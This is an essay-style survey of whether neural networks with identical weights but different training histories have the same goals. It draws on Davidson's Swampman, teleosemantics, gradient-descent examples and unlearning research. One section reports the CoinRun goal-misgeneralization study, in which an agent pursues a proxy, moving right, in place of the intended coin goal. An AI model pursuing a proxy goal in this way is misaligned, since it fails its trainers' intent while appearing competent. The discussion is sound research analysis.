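# Swampman cases for AI: do networks with identical weights but different training histories have the same goals?

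## Swampman and the question it raises for neural networks

Swampman is a thought experiment that the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in his 1987 paper "Knowing One's Own Mind". Philosophers have used it ever since to test whether what a creature thinks and wants depends on its past. Swampman comes into existence by accident as an exact physical copy of a living person, so he has the person's body and brain but not their history. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Two networks could have identical weights, the numbers that govern their behaviour, even though those weights were produced in different ways. If one network has a goal, does the other have the same goal?

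### Davidson's case

Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It seems to recognise his friends, greets them in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on his subject, radical interpretation (working out from scratch what a speaker means).

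Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he never came to know them. He cannot mean what Davidson meant by "house", because he did not learn the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. Davidson did not see how the replica could have any thoughts at all. He did not apply this conclusion to all artificial things. Jackman's *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes a note in which Davidson accepts that an object that someone made, or that arose by accident, might well think. Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a causal history with the things he seems to talk about.

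Before Swampman had a name, Christopher Boorse imagined in 1976 a population of animals that came together by accident, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts. His target was the theory that an organ's function depends on its past, and he thought these animals' organs would have functions anyway. Ruth Millikan described an accidental human double in a 1984 book and reached the same conclusion as Davidson, that the double would have no beliefs, intentions, aspirations, fears or hopes. Her *On Swampkinds* (1996) explains that Davidson had in mind Swampman's lack of learning, whereas she cared more about his lack of an evolutionary history. In her view, a thought needs both kinds of past to refer to anything, since a personal past ties the thought to particular things and an evolutionary past determines how that tie works. A neural network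 has neither kind of past in the ordinary sense. Training is the closest thing it has to each, so arguments about Swampman need some adjusting before they apply to networks.

### Weights, training and goals

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, as a list of numbers. It multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple fixed function, and repeats the process layer after layer until it produces an output. The network's architecture specifies how many layers there are and what feeds into what. The weights and architecture together determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

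Training sets them. In the usual procedure a computer starts from random weights, runs the network on some examples and scores the outputs with a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad by the trainers' standard. It then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L* for the loss, one step in its simplest form is

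*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η ∇*L*(*w*(old))

where ∇*L* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this a great many times. Where trainers want good actions rather than right answers, they often use a reward, a score to push up instead of a loss to push down. The network's training history is the whole actual process: the starting point, the data, the rewards, the updates, and any copying, merging or choosing between candidates along the way.

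The network doesn't need any of this history to run. Someone who has the architecture and weights can delete the data and rewards without changing the outputs. Twin networks are two networks with the same architecture and weights but different training histories.

A goal is a state with a condition of success, and behaviour can go wrong by failing to meet that condition. Having a goal therefore involves more than tending towards an outcome. A river tends to reach the sea, but it does not fail at anything if a dam stops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares desires to beliefs in this respect. A belief is true or false, a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied, and both depend on what the state is about as well as on how the world is.

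Suppose engineers train a network to steer a figure through mazes by rewarding it for reaching the exit, and every exit in the training mazes happens to have a green sign over it. They then test the network in a maze where the green sign hangs in a dead end, and it steers the figure to the sign. The network has made a mistake if its goal is the exit, but it has succeeded if its goal is the sign. Now suppose another team rewarded its network for reaching green signs and arrived at exactly the same weights, leaving aside whether that could happen. In the test maze, this network steers the figure along the same path into the same dead end. Did the exit-trained network make a mistake while the sign-trained network achieved its goal?

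### Two families of answer

On a history-based account, a system's goals depend partly on how the system came to be as it is. The best-developed versions start from biology. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they are for pumping, and many philosophers explain this by saying that natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped. They call pumping the heart's etiological function, meaning the past effect that explains why selection produced or kept it. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, usually its etiological function. One attraction is that a part can have a function it is failing to perform. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Nanay, in *A Modal Theory of Function*, requires any theory of function to allow for such failure, and gives the example of a heart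 that skips a beat. Several teleosemanticists also count learning as a kind of selection, which gives them a reason to look at training. On such an account, the exit-trained network may have gone wrong in the dead end although its twin did not.

On a current-structure account, a system's goals depend only on its present organisation, dispositions or use, whatever its origin. Jerry Fodor takes a similar view of meaning in his answer to Davidson, which Jackman quotes. No water has ever caused Swampman to say "water", but water would cause him to say it in situations close to his actual one, and for Fodor that is enough for the word to mean water. Other philosophers argue that science should classify things by their causal powers, and at the moment of his creation Swampman's inner states can do whatever Davidson's could. Twin networks have the same architecture, weights and dispositions, so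 on this account they seem to have the same goals. This holds only if they are running in the same surroundings, because on a view like Fodor's the surroundings help determine what would cause what. The account must also define error in terms of present facts, perhaps as a clash between what the figure does in this maze and what it would do in most others.

### History as evidence and history as ground

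Both camps can take an interest in the past, so it is easy to mistake what they disagree about. Suppose a woman owns her grandmother's gold ring. Her reason for believing it is gold is that her grandmother bought it from a reputable jeweller. The ring's past is her evidence, and a chemical test would be as good or better. She also believes it is her grandmother's ring, which no chemical test could confirm. An atom-for-atom duplicate would also be gold, but it would not be the ring her grandmother wore. Here the past is the ground of the fact, meaning that it makes the ring her grandmother's.

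The dispute is over whether a network's goals depend only on its present structure or also on its training history. Both sides can treat that history as evidence. If the training records show that every exit had a green sign over it, an engineer has good reason to suspect that the network is pursuing signs, even if she thinks goals depend only on current structure. The two sides disagree about whether history can make a difference to goals once all the facts about the present are fixed. Twin networks, which have identical weights but different training histories, isolate that question, because anything the records reveal about one twin's present workings is also true of the other's. If the twins' goals still differ, the difference must come from their histories.

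Nearly everyone accepts that some mental states depend on history. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's childhood, however vivid his images of it, and he cannot be right in thinking that he is going home to his wife, because the house and the wife are not his. A network with the goal of finishing the task it began yesterday would be in the same position if it began nothing yesterday. The contested cases are goals that don't refer to the past, such as getting to an exit.

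### No history and a different history

Swampman has no history of selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not evolve or develop, God did not create him, and no machine copied him from Davidson. The last condition matters for networks because copying gives a network a history that explains why it resembles the original. A true swamp network would need weights that arose by accident, say through random corruption of a disk, without anybody testing the result and deciding to keep it.

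Unlike Swampman, each of the maze twins has a full history of rewards and updates, and the two histories differ in what earned the reward. The closer precedent is Twin Earth, which Hilary Putnam made famous in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Putnam concluded that "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even when spoken by two perfect duplicates who know no chemistry.

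Jackman argues that Davidson treated Swampman too much like a visitor from Twin Earth. Jackman holds that past use and present dispositions both help to fix what a word means, and that past use carries more weight when the two conflict. If someone switched Davidson with his Twin Earth counterpart, the counterpart would be disposed to call our water "water", but his years of using the word for XYZ would override that disposition. Swampman has no past use to override his dispositions, so he means water by "water" from the start.

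One can doubt that weighting and still accept that the two verdicts are separate. A philosopher might grant that a swamp network has goals and hold that the maze twins have different ones. Another might deny that the swamp network has any goals but attribute the same goal to both twins, because their trainings, despite their differences, favoured the same effect. Dismissing Swampman as too fantastic to consider therefore leaves the question about the twins open.

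### From representation to goals

Most of this literature is about what makes an inner state represent one thing rather than another. A state that represents the exit might only record where the exit is, as a mark on a map does. To be a goal, it must also direct behaviour, so that the system acts to bring about what the state represents. An argument about representation therefore extends to goals only if the network has a state with this directing role and what that state represents determines what counts as success. If both conditions hold and what a state represents depends on history, the goal depends on history too. The directing role could still depend on present structure. In that case, the maze twins would each have a goal, and the state would direct behaviour in the same way in both, but what counted as success would differ between them.

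The argument does not cover systems that have goals without any inner state representing the target, if such systems exist. A more direct argument from history to goals would cover them. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, Richmond (2025) considers it on behalf of his teleosemanticist opponents, who could say that without a history of selection Swampman has no ends, and so has nothing to succeed at. Richmond replies that cognitive scientists would still have plenty to explain. If an animal gets from one place to another more often than chance would predict, they need to explain why, and they can describe what it does as success in some sense unrelated to selection, or simply as a pattern of behaviour. Either description may be enough for cognitive science, but the choice between them matters a good deal for goals, because a mere pattern of behaviour cannot succeed or fail.

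### Swampman in machine learning

Landau and Keren (2026) use Swampman to criticize the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Huh and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2024 after finding that the internal encodings of different models grow more alike as the models get bigger and better. They suggested that the models are all approaching one underlying reality. To measure the likeness, researchers take many pairs of inputs, measure how similar each model's internal activity is for the two inputs in each pair, and check whether the results match across models.

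Landau and Keren reply that this kind of similarity cannot settle what the states represent, drawing on a problem Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose that dogs usually trigger a certain state and that a horse in bad light triggers it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse caused an error, or it might equally represent dogs and badly lit horses, in which case there was no error. Correlation does not determine which reading is right, and the same problem arises for the exits and green signs in the maze. Teleosemanticists choose between the readings by the state's function, which classical versions of the theory trace to evolution.

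Like Swampman, language models did not evolve. Landau and Keren ask whether a state can represent something only if it has the right sort of past, or whether learning, deliberate design, settled patterns of use and the state's role in the system could be enough instead. They favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a new Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but can acquire it as he deals with his surroundings, learns from feedback and falls into stable patterns of success and failure. Landau and Keren conclude that the lack of an evolutionary past need not be a decisive obstacle to representation in language models.

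Because learning and design are also histories, Landau and Keren are mostly comparing evolution with other kinds of history, which makes their question narrower than it looks. On Shea's account, a network with an ordinary training history is hardly a Swampman. Landau and Keren also discuss representation, not goals. Still, their criticism applies fully to twin networks. Twins agree perfectly on every pair of inputs, but if that kind of agreement does not fix what a state represents, it does not show that the twins represent the same things. Landau and Keren recommend looking more closely inside the model to find which components use a given state and what they do with it, but that inspection would also give the same result for both twins. If the exit-trained and sign-trained networks do have different goals, the difference lies in their training, and anyone who holds that their goals differ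 has to explain why training that left no difference in the weights should still matter.

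## Stating the case: can different training produce the same weights?

The exit-trained and sign-trained networks of the maze example could end up with exactly the same weights. If green signs hang over the training exits and nowhere else, the two rewards never differ, and a training program that receives the same rewards makes the same changes to the weights. Two runs can also reach the same weights after seeing different data, though this is much harder in a large network than in a tiny one. How well such a pair works as a Swampman case depends on what "the same weights" means.

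### What counts as the same

A computer stores each weight as a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, often 32 or 16. Two networks have bit-identical weights if they share an architecture and every bit of every weight matches, which anyone can check by comparing the two weight files. If the same software runs both networks in the same way on the same machine, they give the same output for every input.

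The proviso about the machine matters because even one network can give slightly different outputs on different runs. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software often chooses its order of additions by testing which is fastest at the time. These differences come from how a network is run, and two networks with bit-identical weights are equally prone to them.

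A weaker standard counts weights as the same if they are equal within a tolerance. If *w* and *w′* are the two lists of weights, a common measure of the distance between them is

‖*w* − *w′*‖ = √((*w*₁ − *w′*₁)² + (*w*₂ − *w′*₂)² + …)

and the networks pass if this distance is below some small number ε. Researchers who ask whether different data could have produced the same model often use this standard, because rounding makes an exact match a lot to demand. For the Swampman question it is too weak. Near-twins differ in the present, so someone who thinks goals depend only on present structure can say that any difference in their goals comes from there. A difference in the eighth decimal place sounds too small to matter, and usually it is. But a network that picks whichever action has the highest score may have two scores that are almost tied, and then the eighth decimal place decides which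 way the figure turns.

Networks can also compute the same function from plainly different weights. A layer consists of units called neurons, each of which forms its own weighted sum. Take a network with two neurons and the output

*v*₁*h*(*u*₁*x*) + *v*₂*h*(*u*₂*x*)

where *h* is the simple fixed function and the *u*s and *v*s are weights. Swapping *u*₁ with *u*₂ and *v*₁ with *v*₂ changes the list of weights, but the output is the same sum in the other order. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings. Hardly anyone would think that reordering neurons changes a network's goals, any more than renumbering the rooms changes a house.

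Networks that compute the same function can differ by much more than reordering. One might plan a route through each maze while another looks up a stored answer, yet both give the same output for every input. An account on which goals depend on present organisation can assign these two networks different goals without appealing to their past. Only bit-identical weights hold that organisation fixed, so a strict Swampman case requires them. From here on, "twin networks" means networks with bit-identical weights. Even then, a training program may store other numbers alongside the weights, such as running averages of recent slopes, but these affect the network only if training resumes.

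### A network with one weight

The smallest possible network multiplies its input *x* by one weight *w*, so its prediction is *wx*. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the right answer. The slope of the loss is then (*wx* − *y*)*x*, and with a step size of 0.1 each training step is

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − 0.1 (*w*(old)*x* − *y*)*x*

Two training runs start at *w* = 0. Run A trains on the example *x* = 2, *y* = 3 twice. Run B trains on *x* = 3, *y* = 2 and then on *x* = 3, *y* = 3.

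| Step | Run A: example and slope | Run B: example and slope | Weight afterwards in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 3): (0 − 3) × 2 = −6 | (3, 2): (0 − 2) × 3 = −6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (2, 3): (1.2 − 3) × 2 = −3.6 | (3, 3): (1.8 − 3) × 3 = −3.6 | 0.96 |

The runs share no examples, yet they pass through the same values of *w* and stop at the same one. This can happen because the data affect *w* only through the slope, which here is a single number. At *w* = 0, any example whose *x* and *y* multiply to 6 would have produced the same first step.

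The best weight still differs between the two sets of data. Run A's example fits perfectly at *w* = 1.5. Run B's examples pair the same input with two different targets, 2 and 3, so no weight fits them both, and the best compromise is 2.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.833. A weight of 0.96 is therefore too low for A's data and too high for B's. One more step on all of each run's data would move A's weight up to 1.176 and B's down to 0.846.

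A network with one weight has no goals, but it shows how the same weight can be too low judged by one training history and too high judged by another. Someone with a history-based account will want to say something similar about networks that do have goals. The natural reply is that "too low" and "too high" describe how the weight compares with the data and are not properties of the network itself.

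The sums in the table are exact, but a computer rounds them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, with the steps done in the order written, run A ends at 0.9600000000000001 and run B at 0.96, because 0.1 has no exact binary form and the rounding errors differ between the runs. This makes them only near-twins on a computer. They match exactly if the step size is changed to 0.125 and run B's last example to (3, 3.25). Both runs then go from 0 to 0.75 to 1.125, and the computer can store every number along the way exactly. The final weight is still too low for A's data (1.5) and too high for B's (0.875). Strict twins with different data therefore exist and are easy to make.

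### Two rewards that always agree

Having goals requires a more capable system, such as an agent that learns to play a game from rewards. The network receives an image of the game and chooses an action. The training program records each image, the action and the reward that followed, then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

Suppose two engineers train agents on a game in which a figure runs through levels from left to right, with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The first engineer's program gives 10 points when the figure reaches the coin, and the second's gives 10 points when the figure reaches the right-hand end. The coin is placed so that the figure always reaches both at the same moment, and the attempt ends there in both programs.

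Both programs start from the same seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices, so the networks start with the same weights. They see the same first level, choose the same actions and have the same successes and failures. Since the two rules give the same rewards for everything that happened, both programs calculate the same slopes and make the same first update. The networks therefore still have the same weights, and the same argument applies to every later update. If the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result down to the last bit, the two runs end with bit-identical weights.

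The rules only have to give the same rewards on attempts that actually take place. If the figure once jumped over the coin and touched the end first, the programs would give rewards at different moments, and the runs' weights would probably differ after the next update. The rules would also give different rewards on a level with the coin in the middle, but that doesn't matter if no such level comes up in training.

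These networks were trained under different rules, but a critic can object that they don't really have different histories. They saw the same pictures, made the same moves and received the same rewards at the same times, so perhaps they share one history that can be described in two ways. The one-weight runs at least used different examples. Suppose, though, that two workers' payslips match every week. One earns £20 an hour, and the other earns £20 for each chair she finishes, which happens to take her exactly an hour. They are paid for different things. Similarly, the coin explains the rewards in one run and the position explains them in the other. The runs differ in the rule and in what rewards the program would have given in other circumstances, and history-based accounts may disagree about whether this difference can affect a goal.

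### The CoinRun agent

One of this pair is close to an agent that researchers have trained. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple game in which a figure has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the attempt, and nothing else earned points. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps.

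The agent learned to get to the end of these levels competently. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the figure could reach. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

Further tests complicate the idea that the agent had simply learned to reach the end of the level. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the figure could pass through, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. They also examined the critic, a second part of the system that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. In the tests with the open wall, the estimates were highest just before the figure passed through it. So the part that chose actions seemed to favour moving right, the critic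 seemed to favour being at the wall, and neither had settled on the coin.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded only the coin, so nobody has trained the twin rewarded for reaching the end of the level. But if a second team had repeated the run with the same seed on deterministic equipment, using an end-of-level reward that matched the coin reward throughout, it would have obtained the same weights. Its agent would also ignore a moved coin and run through an open wall. It is hard to choose between the coin and the end of the level as the agents' goal, because "move right" fits their behaviour better than either.

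The researchers call what they found goal misgeneralization, and the term applies to only one of the twins. Under their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if it earns little of the intended reward in the new setting but still acts in a goal-directed way. To test whether it is goal-directed, they compare two probabilities for the path *τ* that the agent takes. The first, *p*agt(*τ*), is the probability that something pursuing one of a range of possible goals would take that path, and the second, *p*dev(*τ*), is the probability that a device with fixed responses and no goal would take it. The agent counts as goal-directed if, on average, *p*agt(*τ*) > *p*dev(*τ*). Twins take the same paths, so they get the same result on this test. But when both run past a moved coin, the coin-rewarded agent earns little reward while its twin earns full reward, so only the coin-rewarded agent has misgeneralized.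 This doesn't settle whether their goals differ, since the definition depends on the reward the trainers intended, which differs between the twins by stipulation.

Training the agents on more varied levels makes the intended goal easier to learn, but it also stops the two rewards from producing the same weights. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The two rewards differ on those levels, so the coin-rewarded and end-rewarded runs would end with different weights. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the basic experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that even coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level were enough to produce an agent that went for coins anywhere.

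Later work also suggests that reward isn't the only thing that determines whether an agent goes for the coin or the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the small gain may come from getting stuck or killed less often. It also describes an agent trained with a different algorithm, ACE, which kept learning in the test levels without reward information. That agent turned back to get the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. If a run of ACE that rewarded reaching the end matched this one in everything else, it would produce the same agent, which would go back for coins without ever having been rewarded for coins as such.

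### Whether weights reveal the data behind them

The coin twins share all their data. Researchers have also studied whether networks trained on different data can have the same weights, mostly for privacy reasons. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) examines attempts to remove the influence of a person's data from a model after that person withdraws consent. Some researchers had defined a model as having unlearned a photograph if training without the photograph could have produced the model's weights.

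Thudi and colleagues object that training with the photograph could have produced the same weights too. They argue that two datasets with no example in common can lead to weights as similar as one likes, and since a computer stores only finitely many digits, sufficiently similar weights are identical. As the one-weight network illustrates, this is because each step of ordinary training uses only the average slope over a small batch, and different batches can have the same average. The paper compares training to building a Lego castle from borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in the wall.

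They conclude that whether a model has unlearned something depends on the procedure someone carried out, and can't be determined from the weights. Having learned from a dataset is then a fact about a model's history, much as having belonged to someone's grandmother is a fact about a ring's history. It doesn't follow that goals also depend on history, because "learned from" describes a past event on any view.

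A counting argument supports the claim that different training data can produce the same weights. One small image classifier that Suliman and colleagues used has 61,706 weights, which at 32 bits each can be set in 2¹˒⁹⁷⁴˒⁵⁹² ways. It learns from pictures of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels in 256 shades, so there are 2³˒¹³⁶˒⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 500 pictures, and ignoring their order barely reduces the exponent. Since there are far more possible batches of 500 pictures than possible settings of the weights, at least two different batches must lead from any given starting point to bit-identical weights after one training step. But almost all of these possible pictures look like television static, and the count doesn't guarantee that a batch of real digits produces the same weights as any other batch.

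The slopes from a single example reveal much more about the data than the slopes from a batch. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected classifier, where every neuron takes input from the whole layer before it, two different examples never produce the same slopes if each has one correct label. This result didn't apply to the one-weight network because it lacked a bias, an adjustable number added to a neuron's sum. With a bias *b*, the network predicts *wx* + *b*. The slope for *b* is the error, and the slope for *w* is the error times *x*, so dividing the slope for *w* by the slope for *b* gives *x*. Starting from zero, the example (2, 3) now gives slopes of −6 for *w* and −3 for *b*, while (3, 2) gives −6 and −2. Runs A and B would therefore have different biases after the first step.

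Different batches can still produce the same average slopes. Starting from zero, a batch containing (1, 1) and (3, 1) gives average slopes of −2 and −1, and so does a batch containing (2, 1) twice. More generally, Suliman and colleagues prove that when a batch is large enough relative to the network's first layer, infinitely many other batches produce the same slopes. However, their proof allows inputs to take any numerical value, so the matching "images" may have pixel values that no image file permits. They suspect that finding a match made of valid images may be computationally infeasible.

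Papers disagree somewhat about how common matches are, largely because of the difference between identical and nearly identical weights. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions under which the weights at a given step provably could not have come from different data at that step. The conditions held at every point the researchers sampled, including points that earlier methods had classed as reachable from other data. Suliman and colleagues note that this analysis covers substitutions drawn from the existing dataset, as earlier work had considered, so it doesn't exclude matches from data outside it.

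Matches from elsewhere do exist, but they are rare. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, take one training example and ask how much of the space of possible examples would give the same slopes within a tolerance ε. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of matching examples shrinks in proportion to ε, and for small enough ε in proportion to ε*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of values that make up an example. For a broader class of models they show, under some assumptions about smoothness, that the volume shrinks at least as fast as

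ε^((*d* − *r*)/2)

where *r*, which is smaller than *d*, counts the directions in which changing the example has little effect on the slopes. With *d* = 100 and *r* = 2, halving the tolerance divides this bound by 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion. Someone drawing examples at random from any reasonably spread-out source would practically never find a match.

Dixit and colleagues also show that a matching example need not resemble the original. In one of their constructions, two points can be arbitrarily far apart and still have nearly the same effect on the weights. This matters for the Swampman question because an interesting pair of networks needs training histories that favoured different things, and such histories can in principle have nearly the same effect. A pair trained on different photographs of cats would hardly test anyone's views about goals, since nobody thinks the goal depends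 on which cats appeared.

### Why near-misses don't stay near

None of these limits affects the coin twins, whose slopes match because everything that goes into the calculation matches. The twins do need deterministic computation, and Suliman and colleagues measured how nearly ordinary supervised training achieves it. They trained the digit classifier, saved its weights at each step, and recomputed every step from the one before. With the software's speed tests switched off, repeating the calculation on the same model of graphics processor gave an error of exactly zero. Repeating it on a different model gave an error of about 10⁻⁶ per step, because the two processors carry out the same operations in different ways. So repeating a training run on different equipment may not produce a twin by the strict standard. Training by reward also requires holding other things fixed, such as the game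 simulator and the random choice of actions.

Even a gap of one part in a million can grow. Baluta and colleagues found that small errors grew during training until the final models were observably different. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this growth directly. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen point, made two copies, and slightly altered the weights of one. Then they trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, with every other source of randomness removed.

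The researchers moved in a straight line from one copy's final weights to the other's and measured how much the loss rose along the way. A large rise means that training has taken the two networks to different valleys of low loss, and little or no rise means that they lie in the same one. Altering even a single weight at the very start of training reliably led to different valleys. The same alterations had much less effect when made as little as 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only very large alterations had any such effect.

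The copies differed by more than the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues searched for a reordering that would line the networks up, and it did not lower the rise in loss at all. They think a better search might lower it but probably wouldn't, and the networks' internal activity differed too. Networks that had already trained for a long time were far more stable, although more of that training made some language models less stable. The experiments were mostly on classifying images and text, and landing in different valleys doesn't show that two networks have different goals, since both copies can do the task about equally well.

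The results still suggest that if two reward rules gave different rewards only once, in the first few minutes of training, the resulting networks would probably have quite different weights, while a single difference near the end might leave the weights nearly identical. Separate runs also don't converge on the same weights merely because they are learning the same task. If two large trained networks have bit-identical weights, then probably either one is a copy of the other or somebody ran the same computation twice.

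## Tracing the origin: networks found at random

A program can also pick a network's weights at random, without computing any slopes. A network chosen this way seems closer to Swampman than either of the coin twins, which both went through long training runs. But Swampman did not have to pass a test, whereas people who draw networks at random usually test them and throw most of them away.

### How guess-and-check works

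The simplest method is guess-and-check. Someone chooses an architecture and a range for the weights, say −1 to 1. A program draws every weight at random from that range and runs the resulting network on the training examples. If the network gets them all right, the program keeps it. Otherwise it discards the weights and draws a new set, making no use of how close the last one came.

How long a random search takes depends on which lists of weights count as a success. If only one list of ten weights counts, and each weight is either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely lists, so a program draws the right one once in 1,024 draws on average. If only one list of a million 16-bit weights counts, and every value is equally likely, the chance per draw is 2^(−16,000,000), or one in a number with about 4.8 million digits.

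Guess-and-check is far easier than that, because any weights that fit the data will do. If a network's labels for two classes of pictures were coin tosses, all *n* training pictures would be labeled correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) uses this baseline. For 16 pictures the probability is one in 65,536, however many weights the network has. Random networks don't behave exactly like coin tosses. Some produce the same label for almost every picture, which can lower the chance of a fit when there are only a few pictures. Under the coin-toss baseline, each extra picture doubles the expected number of draws, so guess-and-check is hopeless for large training sets.

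Drawing weights at random is also hopeless for reproducing the behaviour of one particular large network, even if the weights needn't match exactly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated the chance that its random starting weights would already give almost the same predictions as the trained model at about one in 10^(360,000,000). This is about as likely as guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Their method tends to underestimate this chance, and it counts only a region of weights around the trained ones. The estimate also doesn't cover the looser requirement of drawing a language model that is merely as good as Pythia.

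### Whether a lucky draw works on new data

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, tried guess-and-check on LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights. They used between 2 and 32 training pictures from two classes, such as two handwritten digits. LeNet can label its training pictures perfectly and still get 10,000 test pictures wrong, so a random network that fits the training pictures won't necessarily do well on new ones. But the networks they found did about as well on the test pictures as ordinarily trained networks with similar loss. When they didn't match the networks by loss, ordinary training did much better. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among all the weights that fit the training data, those that also work on new data occupy much more volume than those that don't, so a random draw tends to land on them.

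Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks from each method and 16 training pictures of the digits 0 and 7. Guess-and-check averaged 82.8% on test pictures. Ordinary training averaged 83.6% when it started, as in the earlier study, from weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1. But weights that large make the loss tiny as soon as the network gets every training picture right, so the slopes nearly vanish and training almost stops. With standard starting weights, ordinary training reached 96.3%. The change didn't improve guess-and-check, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't alter which class scores higher. Random networks that fit the data therefore do far better than chance on new pictures, but not as well as networks trained from standard starting weights.

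A tiny network shows why they do better than coin tosses. It has three neurons and the output

*v*₁*h*(*u*₁*x*) + *v*₂*h*(*u*₂*x*) + *v*₃*h*(*u*₃*x*)

where *h* leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0, a function called ReLU. If each of the six weights is −1, 0 or 1, there are 729 possible settings. Let the only training example be the input 1 with the right answer 1. Of the 729 settings, 150 fit it, so about one draw in five passes. All 150 give the same outputs for positive inputs, but they differ for negative ones:

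| Output for the input −1 | Settings that fit the training example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84 |
| 1 | 30 |
| −1 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 |
| −2 | 3 |

A network needs only one working neuron to output 0. The other two can be idle, and a neuron is idle if either of its weights is 0, whatever the other weight is. To output 2, a network needs all three neurons, and every weight has to be right. If the true rule gives 0 for negative inputs, a random network that fits the example has a 56% chance of following it, compared with 20% if the five rules were equally likely.

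Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a general version of this for ReLU networks. Suppose a small network with *w* neurons in each of *d* layers can explain the data, and someone draws a larger network, with *W* neurons in each of *D* layers, evenly from all those that fit *n* training examples. Then the chance that its answer to a new input is off by more than a set tolerance is, with high probability, at most about

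*wdWD*/*n*

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling *W* doubles this bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. As in the tiny network, the reason is that there are a great many ways to build a small network into a large one. Madhow and Wang add that nobody could feasibly run this method of learning.

Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights, computed each network's output across a grid of inputs, and measured how complicated the resulting pattern was, for example by how well it compressed. Virtually all the ReLU networks gave simple patterns, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. Complicated patterns need finely adjusted weights, which a random draw is unlikely to produce. This tendency depends on the architecture,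 though. With a sine function in place of ReLU, the patterns became far more complicated as the number of layers or the size of the weights increased.

Making the network bigger has no consistent effect on guess-and-check. Chiang and colleagues reported that it did better with wider networks, but Peleg and Hein object that the loss measure behind this result can't be used to compare networks of different widths. In their own tests, extra width hardly affected random networks but improved trained ones, and extra depth made both worse. Matrix factorisation is a simplified problem in which the network is a product of matrices that has to reproduce a target matrix. In this setting, guess-and-check provably generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied together. For networks with binary weights, estimates suggest that the advantage of ordinary training over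 guess-and-check generally shrinks as the training set grows.

All these networks label pictures or fit numerical data, and hardly anyone would say they have goals. The same procedure could in principle find a network that steers a figure through mazes, but the search takes longer as the test gets harder.

### Random weights that someone searched through

Some networks with random weights have been through much more selection than guess-and-check involves. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, drew the weights of a large image classifier at random and never adjusted them. By switching off some of its connections, they obtained a smaller network that matched a trained classifier, ResNet-34, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such subnetworks are to be expected in a wide enough network. If a network contains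 *S* subnetworks and each has a tiny chance *q* of being good enough, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − *q*)^*S*. As the full network gets wider, *S* grows so fast that this chance soon approaches zero.

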